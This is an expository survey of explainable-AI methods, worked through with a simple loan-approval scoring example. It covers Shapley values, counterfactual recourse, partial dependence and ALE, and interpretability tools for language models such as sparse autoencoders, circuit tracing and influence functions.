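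Integrated gradients approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For an image with 100 × 100 pixels, Shapley's method would take 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering of the pixels. Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals and usable gradients, so an analyst who can only submit applications can't apply it. It is also a poor fit for yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant has a savings account, because the line passes through values between yes and no, and the training data doesn't determine how a network should treat them.

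### Choosing the baseline

All the attributions so far compare the refused applicant with one approved applicant. Different baselines give different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gap | Income | Savings | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, savings, no loan | 90 | −80 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| High income, savings, existing loan | 80 | −70 | −40 | −30 | 0 |
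| No high income, no savings, no loan | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 45 | −35 | −17.5 | −12.5 | −5 |

The third row is arithmetically correct, but it makes the existing loan the only reason for the score. It explains why this applicant scored lower than another refused applicant, so it would be plausible but misleading in a refusal letter.

That baseline is easy to choose by accident, because software often uses zero for every feature. The result then depends on how the lender coded its data. If the third column recorded "free of debt" instead of "existing loan", the refused applicant would have zeros in all three columns, just like the baseline, and every attribution would be zero. Image models have a similar problem with the usual black baseline. Integrated gradients always gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even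 if the network uses that colour to identify a black cat.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that there may be no neutral baseline, so many people average over several. But an average can hide large differences between baselines. The −12.5 for savings comes from values of 0 against applicants without savings, −20 against those with savings only and −30 against those who also have a high income. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore recommends first asking a question that compares the case with something specific, then choosing baselines that fit the question. For example, if an applicant asks why others got a loan, the baselines should be people who got one.

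*Do not explain without context* (2021) makes the same point with credit data. Using all past customers as the reference explains why a prediction differs from the average, which is not what most rejected customers ask. In the paper's example, using only customers who repaid instead of all customers made little difference, because most had repaid.

A lender that compares refused applicants with successful ones still has to choose which successful ones to use, as the first two rows of the table show. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) selects real applicants who passed in two ways and points out that neither follows from Shapley's rule. A lender has to justify its selection method separately and should use the same method for everybody.

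### Features that go together

Averaging over past applicants raises another problem when features are correlated. To calculate v(S), the method has to fill in values for the features outside S. It can draw them from the whole population (the marginal approach) or only from people who match the case on the features in S (the conditional approach).

Suppose the lender also records home ownership, which the loan formula does not use. Everyone with savings owns a home, and nobody else does. Income, savings and existing loans are independent of each other, and half the applicants have each. The refused applicant owns no home.

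| Approach | Income | Savings | Home ownership | Existing loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −17.5 | −12.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Conditional | −16.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −5 |

Under the conditional approach, home ownership gets a larger share than the existing loan, even though changing home ownership would not change the score. Its share is −6.7 because learning that the applicant has no home reveals that they have no savings. The marginal approach gives home ownership zero, but it has to score people who have savings and no home, and no such people exist.

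*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal approach by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Changing the savings field doesn't change the home ownership field. Explaining the program therefore means changing its inputs independently, even if savings and home ownership are related in the real world.

The strongest objection is that a model's behaviour on people who could not exist may be arbitrary, because it never trained on any. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), a dishonest model owner can change the explanations of real cases by manipulating this behaviour.

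In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that assuming features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", and extend Kernel SHAP to correlated features. However, they measure accuracy by treating conditional Shapley values as the true values, so their results do not show that the conditional approach is better for every purpose.

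Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict defaults using records from a lending website. They then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, in the order that the attributions suggested. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal order. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is exactly the amount that setting the feature to its average removes from the model's output.

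The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an invented drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of those 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the trained model hadn't used but that carried similar information to the ones it had. Conditional values may therefore suit a biologist who uses a model to learn about a disease, but an applicant who asks what a lender's model did needs marginal values. Conditional values can also give weight to a protected attribute that the developer left out of the model, which makes them relevant to searches for bias.

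Users often do not know whether their SHAP values are conditional or marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but suggested assuming that the inputs are independent to simplify the calculation. The popular shap package implements the marginal version, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

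Conditional values are also harder to compute, because each set of features needs its own estimate of the other features' likely values. This estimate is unreliable if few or no past applicants match the case, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that sparse data can produce counterintuitive attributions. One accurate method trains a separate model for every set of features, which means 256 models for eight features.

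Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a model already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes the lender's data as part of its input and can predict from any set of features straight away. It gave the best estimates in most of their tests and was slightly behind in the rest, at a fraction of the running time. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better in simulations where the data was normal, but lost much of their accuracy where it wasn't. The tests used few features because the number of sets still doubles with each added feature.

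Another solution is to attribute the score to groups of related features. The study of gradient-boosted credit models sorts its features into six groups, so 64 model outputs give exact values for each comparison. Grouping makes the explanation vaguer, because an applicant who sees a large value for the credit card group cannot tell whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

### Attributions to combinations of features

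Shapley values divide the effect of a combination among its members, which hides the combination itself. Newer methods report it separately. For two features i and j, the interaction is the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each alone:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For income and savings, starting from the approved applicant, this is 20 − 40 − 50 + 90 = 20. The explanation then has four numbers: −50 for income, −40 for savings, −10 for the existing loan and +20 for income and savings together. They add up to −80, and a reader can use them to work out the scores of all eight kinds of applicant. The Shapley values −40, −30 and −10 are not enough to work out those scores.

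In larger models the interaction can vary with the other features, so researchers average it over the sets S. They disagree about how to weight the sets and how to treat combinations of more features than the explanation reports. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) considers three main versions for Shapley values. It also covers integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients again to the attributions themselves, dividing each feature's attribution among all the features that influence it.

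The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which records the model's outputs for a sample of feature sets, fits decision trees to these outputs and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. Where it helps, a final step uses the same sample to estimate the trees' errors and correct for them.

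Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods, with both small and large samples. The correction is useful for single features and for pairs in smaller problems, but for larger combinations it can add more random error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. In one of their applications, a model scores how well a caption matches a picture. The word "dog" and the image patch that contains the dog affect the score mostly as a pair, so separate values for words and patches don't show their joint effect.

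*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) also uses a stand-in for the model, with a mathematical structure that makes the number of evaluations grow in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. The results are exact for the stand-in, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the two match.

Interactions also limit what people can learn from ordinary SHAP values. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease and sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. A plot shows higher SHAP values for age in older patients, so the doctor concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of their examples with such a plot, the prediction fell when they raised a patient's age and left everything else the same. The SHAP values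 of other features can also depend on age, and the plot for age does not show them. The doctor's inference is safe only if the model is additive (has no interactions) or is close to additive for similar patients.

They propose that whoever provides the explanation should check this and report the result on an "explanation card". For the 50 most similar patients, the provider varies the age, records how the prediction changes and plots the largest and smallest changes next to the SHAP values. If the two are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age. For the loan model, such a card would show that savings add 20 points for people without a high income and 40 for people with one, which is more useful to an applicant than the single figure of 30.

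## Finding what would change a decision and summarising a whole model

Compared with an approved applicant who scores 90, the refused applicant has a Shapley value of −40 for income, the largest of the three in magnitude. The applicant might conclude that a high income would be enough to get the loan. The lender can check this by running the model on the seven other kinds of applicant.

| Change | New score | Decision |
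|---|---|---|
| High income | 40 | refused |
| Savings | 30 | refused |
| No existing loan | 20 | refused |
| High income, no existing loan | 50 | refused |
| Savings, no existing loan | 40 | refused |
| High income and savings | 80 | approved |
| All three | 90 | approved |

No single change would have been enough to get the loan. The counterfactual explanation with the fewest changes is that the applicant would have received the loan with a high income and savings, whether or not they paid off their existing loan.

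Both changes are necessary because the refusal has two separate reasons. Nobody without a high income can score more than 40, and nobody without savings can score more than 50. A letter that gave only one reason would be true, but an applicant who acted on it would be refused again.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in explanations that language models write when a rule system denies a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a home. Either one rules out admission, but the model's explanation mentioned only the assets. In six of the seven rule systems studied, which came from computer access control and US benefits, fixing only one reason for a denial almost never helped when there were several. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left out something else the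 person had to change.

### Searching for the closest approved case

Trying every combination is impossible with thirty features, or with amounts such as exact income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search instead. They wanted explanations that a lender could give without disclosing its model, and the EU's highest court has since mentioned explanations of this kind in a ruling on credit assessment. The search keeps the trained model f fixed and adjusts the inputs, looking for the x′ that solves

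min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original case. In practice, the software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

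d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes features with different units comparable. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

The choice of distance made a large difference in their experiment, in which a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared differences, the search gave race values such as 0.3, although the data code it as 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, some counterfactuals had impossible grade averages, such as −1.6. With the weighted distance, earlier grades stayed the same. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted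 an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the student's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way of changing the result.

The loan model has similar problems. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, the closest input that scores 60 has a high income and half a savings account. If they can only be 0 or 1 and every change counts equally, the squared term causes a different error. A high income and no existing loan score 50, which is 10 below the target, while a high income and savings score 80, which is 20 above it. Both change two features, so the search returns the first, and the lender would refuse that applicant. The lender can avoid this by penalising only scores below 60. It should also run every counterfactual through the model before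 sending it to anyone.

Later methods require the new case to be realistic, which rules out a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. They also require the change to be possible for the person, which rules out becoming younger. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 search methods and describes the trade-offs between them. Exact solvers can guarantee the best solution under these constraints but become slow on large models. Methods that follow the model's gradients are fast but may produce unrealistic cases. Searching among real past cases mostly avoids this problem but works only if the data contain suitable cases.

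Even very similar methods can produce clearly different counterfactuals, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Two loan applicants with the same record could therefore get different advice if the lender changed its explanation software between their applications. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one isn't always the most useful. For example, an applicant who can't increase their income may still be able to request a smaller loan.

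### From a counterfactual to an action

Recourse is an action a person can take in the world to reverse a decision. A counterfactual describes a different input to the model, and an action meant to produce that input may change other features as well. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and this person is $25,000 short. The closest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance. That is enough for approval, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, whereas the salary counterfactual implies a raise of $25,000.

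Side effects can also make advice fail. A farmer might move a rice field uphill because the model predicts a better harvest at that altitude, but the field would also be colder, so the harvest might not improve. In the loan model, an applicant with a high income, savings and an existing loan scores 80. If this person uses the savings to pay off the loan, the score falls to 50 and the lender refuses the application. The applicant gains 10 points for having no loan but loses the 40 points for having savings.

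Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest input, using a causal model to predict everything the action will change. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without a causal model, because accurate ones are hard to build and hard to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records, where side effects don't matter. For example, if a lender had stored a high-income applicant's blank savings field as "no savings", the explanation that savings would have led to approval would alert the applicant to the mistake.

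### Whether the advice still works later

Saving money or finding a better job can take years, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. A basic search stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so even a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision again. In the loan example, a high income and savings give 80 points, 20 more than necessary. An applicant with both would still be approved if the threshold rose to 75, but not if it rose to 85. Paying off the loan as well would be enough in either case, but the applicant would have to do more.

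In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals stay valid after a model changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals with several methods, and tested them on 1,000 changed models per dataset. The changes included training on a different sample, starting from different random parameters, using another network design and slightly altering the existing parameters. The table shows results for two of the datasets, on home-equity credit and breast cancer. The size of the change to the input is an average over all features, in units of each feature's typical spread.

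| Method | Credit: still valid | Credit: size of change | Cancer: still valid | Cancer: size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest real case with the desired result | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS, designed for small parameter changes | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| RNCE, designed for small parameter changes | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
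| RobX, which avoids unstable regions | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |

On the credit data, the original search's advice failed in almost half the tests. RobX checks whether small random variations of a candidate also get the desired result, and if not, moves the candidate towards a more stable real case. Its advice almost always remained valid, but required changes more than twice as large. APΔS looks like the best choice on the credit data, with small changes and 95% validity, but on the cancer data only 11% of its counterfactuals remained valid when the researchers retrained the network from different random parameters. Its formal guarantee covers only small changes to the existing parameters. Those changes altered 1% of the models' predictions on average, while retraining on a new sample altered 5%. A lender should test its method against the kind of update it makes.

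*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison that fits this pattern. None of the closest counterfactuals withstood every small parameter change within a fixed limit, while all of those from three of the four methods designed to withstand such changes did. Their counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original cases as the closest ones, or more.

Applicants can also invalidate advice by following it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that selects job candidates partly by their activity on the programming website GitHub. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active, many will use tools that create activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. A degree can remain useful evidence because earning one gives candidates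 knowledge.

The researchers simulated this process, including a college-admission case based on real data. When they retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% if the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or from causal methods that aim only to change the prediction. It did not fall if the advice came from a method that recommends only actions that improve the applicant's real qualifications. The simulations made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so the 80% fall illustrates how badly advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The lender's advice could become invalid in the same way if applicants borrowed their savings.

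The applicant's circumstances may change even if the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and simulated trends in people's features over time. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice failed, even with methods designed to be robust. Inflation could make advice fail, for example by making it harder to save.

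Günther and colleagues describe an applicant who is told she needs another $10,000 in the bank. She plans to save $5,000 a year, but she will be two years older when she reaches the target, and the advice may no longer be right. On their explanation card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to build up savings of 100 marks stays valid only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition an applicant is unlikely to guess.

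A person may also narrowly miss the recommended value, for example with an income just below the lender's cut-off for "high". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2021 study which found that counterfactuals for minority groups were more sensitive to small differences in the input. Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments don't test this, because they change the model and keep the applicants' data the same.

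### Permutation importance

Developers and auditors often need to know how a model behaves across all applicants. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst measures the model's average error on a dataset, randomly shuffles one column so that people get each other's values, and measures the error again:

importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

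Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, half have an existing loan and 60% have savings, independently of each other. Suppose also that the model predicts every case in the original data correctly. In a large dataset, the results are as follows.

| Shuffled column | Increase in wrong decisions | Increase in mean squared error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 30 percentage points | 930 |
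| Savings | 24 percentage points | 480 |
| Existing loan | 0 | 50 |

Shuffling changes the income entry of half the applicants, but this changes the decision only for the 60% with savings, so 30% of decisions change. The importance of the existing loan depends on which error the analyst measures.

Another approach is to remove a feature, retrain the model and compare the errors. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that this measures how much the training method needs the feature, not how much a particular model relies on it. If home ownership always matches savings, a model retrained without savings can use home ownership instead, with no increase in error. The measured importance of savings would then be zero, although the lender's current model relies on it heavily.

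### Partial dependence and individual curves

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. To find out, an analyst can set the feature to the same value for everyone, average the model's outputs and repeat this for other values. The result is the feature's partial dependence:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of person i)

With the same applicants as before, the average score is 69 if everyone has a high income and 27 if nobody does. The partial dependence therefore gives a high income 42 points, but no applicant gains exactly that. The 60% with savings gain 50 points and the 40% without gain 30 (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42). Every high-income applicant without savings scores 40 or 50 and is refused, but a reader could miss this because the average of 69 is above the threshold of 60.

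Individual conditional expectation curves, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced, avoid this problem by showing a separate line for each person. In the loan model, the lines for people with savings rise by 50 and the others by 30, so the analyst can see that income interacts with another feature. In another model, a feature might add 50 points for half the people and subtract 50 for the rest, and its partial dependence would be flat even though the feature affects everyone.

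The average also depends on the people in the dataset. In the lender's faulty records, 57% of group A and 42% of group B appear to have savings. The partial dependence of a high income is therefore 41.4 points in group A and 38.4 in group B, although the model uses the same formula for both. An analyst who saw only these figures might wrongly conclude that the model treats income differently in the two groups.

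### Questions about people who do not exist

Like marginal Shapley values, partial dependence and permutation importance combine one person's value with other people's features, so they create impossible combinations when features are correlated. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. If 60% of applicants have both savings and a home, and the other 40% have neither, shuffling the savings column creates an impossible combination in about 48% of the records. A flexible model's outputs for such combinations may be arbitrary.

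Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, as an alternative to partial dependence. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For the people in each interval, it calculates how much the output changes when their value moves from the lower end to the upper end and everything else stays the same. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages:

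ALEⱼ(x) = Σ over intervals up to x: average of [f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features)]

A constant then shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero.

Suppose another lender's model gives one point per 1,000 of income to people without savings and two points per 1,000 to people with savings. Incomes run from 0 to 60,000. The half of applicants who earn up to 30,000 have no savings, and everyone who earns more has some.

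| Method | Points gained from 0 to 30,000 | Points gained from 30,000 to 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 45 | 45 |
| Average score of the real people at each income | 30 | 90 |
| ALE | 30 | 60 |

Partial dependence gives 45 points in both halves because it includes people who don't exist, namely poor people with savings and rich people without them. Averaging the scores of real people avoids this, but it attributes to income a 30-point jump at 30,000 that comes from having savings. ALE avoids both errors and needs fewer model outputs. For 1,000 people and 50 income levels, partial dependence needs 50,000 outputs and ALE about 2,000.

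An ALE curve can still mislead someone who reads it as a forecast for one person. The curve rises 50 points between 20,000 and 50,000, but a person who moves between those values without starting to save gains only 30, because the upper part of the curve is calculated entirely from people with savings.

For permutation importance, a common remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. This requires another model to make that prediction (*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, 2019). Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the shuffled data follow the same distribution as the original if the correlations have a suitable form.

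Restricting the shuffle changes what the importance means. If home ownership predicts savings perfectly, the restricted shuffle leaves every savings value unchanged, so savings gets an importance of zero even though the formula uses it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that restricted and unrestricted measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated. As with marginal and conditional Shapley values, the choice depends on the question. The unrestricted measure shows what the formula uses, and the restricted one shows whether savings adds any information.

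### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate imitates the black box across the whole dataset, while LIME's linear model does so only near one case. The developer runs the black box on many cases and trains a small tree or linear model to predict its outputs, not the real outcomes. A common measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f is the black box, g the surrogate and f̄ the black box's average output. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average.

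The scorecard without the pair term, 15 + 40·I + 30·S − 10·D, can serve as a surrogate for the loan formula. It is off by 5 points for every applicant, so its average squared error is 25. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the scores have a variance of 675 and R² is 0.96. Yet the 40 points for a high income are wrong for every applicant. A high R² shows that the surrogate's scores are close to the formula's, but the surrogate may calculate them differently.

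For yes-or-no decisions, developers often report the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original model agree. A surrogate that approves everyone with a high income agrees with the loan model on six of the eight kinds of applicant, or 75%, but so does one that refuses everyone. Developers should therefore compare a surrogate's agreement with that of one that always gives the original model's most common decision. They should also measure agreement on cases that the surrogate was not trained on.

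The developer should also measure the surrogate's fit separately for each group of applicants. If a surrogate agrees with the black box on 960 of 1,000 applicants, all 40 disagreements could be among 80 self-employed people. The surrogate would then differ from the black box on half of that group, despite an overall agreement of 96%.

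## Explaining large language models after training

Attribution, counterfactual search and partial dependence work best when a model's inputs are a few named features, such as income and savings. A large language model receives text. Suppose the lender uses one to reply to each applicant's 300-word letter. If every word counts as a feature, exact Shapley values require the model's output for 2³⁰⁰ versions of the letter, a number with 91 digits. Sampling would reduce the work, but a missing word is still a poor baseline because deleting a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as deleting "no" from "I have no savings" does.

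The output causes difficulties too. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. An attribution for the word "decline" in a reply may therefore assign most of the credit to "Unfortunately", which the model itself just wrote. The same refusal can also be worded in thousands of ways, so an analyst has to decide which differences between two replies matter.

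The older methods still work for narrower questions. If the model only has to answer "approve" or "refuse" and each application consists of five documents, an analyst can treat each document as a feature and test every combination in only 2⁵ = 32 runs. The result shows which documents affected the decision but not how the model used them. To learn more, researchers study the model's internal activity, its training data or the reasons it writes down.

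### Splitting internal activity into features

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These numbers have no labels unless developers have built the model around named concepts. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think one cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

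For example, a tiny model might represent the three features of the loan formula with only two activations.

| Concept in the text | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 0 |
| Savings | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Existing loan | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Activation 1 responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such activations as a combination of internal features, of which only a few are active at once. These internal features are patterns inside the model, unlike the input features of the loan formula. A simple version of the training minimises

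‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and aᵢ is the strength of internal feature i, which can't be negative. The activations −0.5 and 0.87 could come from savings with a strength of 1. They could also come from income, savings and an existing loan with strengths of 1, 2 and 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 1 in one case and 4 in the other, so the penalty favours savings alone. This works only if few concepts occur together. In a text where all three were equally strong, the activations would cancel out to zero and the autoencoder would find nothing.

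Researchers label an internal feature by collecting texts in which it is active and looking for what those texts have in common. A short label can lose detail. For example, a feature labelled "Texas" may be active mainly in texts about law and government in Texas.

### Following an answer through the model

Researchers at Anthropic use these features to trace how a model produces individual answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its internal features can replace the neurons in a more readable substitute for the original model.

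For one prompt and one output token, the researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active internal features, the possible outputs and "error nodes", which contain whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the terms of the loan formula add up to a score. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the less important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

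*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million internal features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

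A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group of features that promotes capitals, it produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

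Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does. The replacement is also far from exact. On a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, though they left out cases where the original was most confident. For single prompts, the error nodes make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

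The graphs also do not show why the model's attention heads move information from one particular token to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to include these reasons.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

While Anthropic was developing its graphs, other researchers found that sparse autoencoders often had no practical advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used them to build probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations. It tested conditions in which autoencoders might help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results in finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses that had seemed promising. In March 2025 a Google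 DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority (update cited in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, 2025).

Other criticisms concern the features themselves. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, according to work cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). An auditor who finds no feature for ethnicity can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, since another autoencoder might have found one. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a finding that automatic interpretability scores for features do not distinguish trained models from random ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

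Supporters can reply that probes are the wrong test. A researcher must know which property to look for before training a probe, while an autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody thought of. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites work that uses autoencoders to generate hypotheses this way, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out such uses. Researchers have also moved to related tools such as transcoders. Experiments like the swap of Texas for California are a better reply because they change the original model's answer as predicted, even if another set of features would have described the model equally well. But each experiment supports only the mechanism it tests, so these results don't justify treating a list of internal features as a complete inventory of a model.

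### Tracing an output to training data

An attribution graph shows how a model computes an answer but not where it learned to do so. The direct way to find out whether a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation. An influence function, a tool from statistics that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimates the result without retraining:

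I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output to explain, and L is the model's error on each. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the error on the example changes with the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training error curves as the parameters change, and multiplying ∇L(z) by its inverse gives the expected shift in the parameters if the example were removed. The gradient ∇L(z′) shows how that shift would affect the error on the output. A positive value means that removing the example would increase this error, so the example helped.

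Suppose a simple model gives one fixed score to everyone with a high income, savings and no existing loan. It learns this score from five past records. Four contain the correct score of 90, but a typing error has changed the fifth to 40. With half the squared error as L, training gives the average, 80. The gradient is 80 − 40 = 40 for the faulty record and −10 for each of the others, and H is 1. For a new applicant who should score 90, the influence is −10 × 40 = −400 for the faulty record and 100 for each correct one. The negative value correctly marks the faulty record as harmful. The method estimates that removing this record would raise the model's score by 40/5 = 8 points, to 88, while retraining without it gives 90. With 1,000 records instead of five, the estimated change would differ from the actual change by only about 0.1%.

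The formula is much harder to apply to large networks. It assumes that training has reached a point where the error curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop earlier. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so the software has to approximate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the data.

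Researchers therefore check influence scores by retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes one test, which trains models on random subsets of the data and measures how well the scores predict the models' outputs. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues designed a more specific test. They filtered the training data for sentences with a certain property, such as the pattern in "There are few cars", and trained one small language model with the sentences their filters found and one with them removed. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right. Influence functions should rank the removed sentences highly for those cases.

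Results varied widely. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. For facts, such as which city is the capital of France, the figure was at most 35%. On the Wikipedia data, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. The top-ranked results also included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

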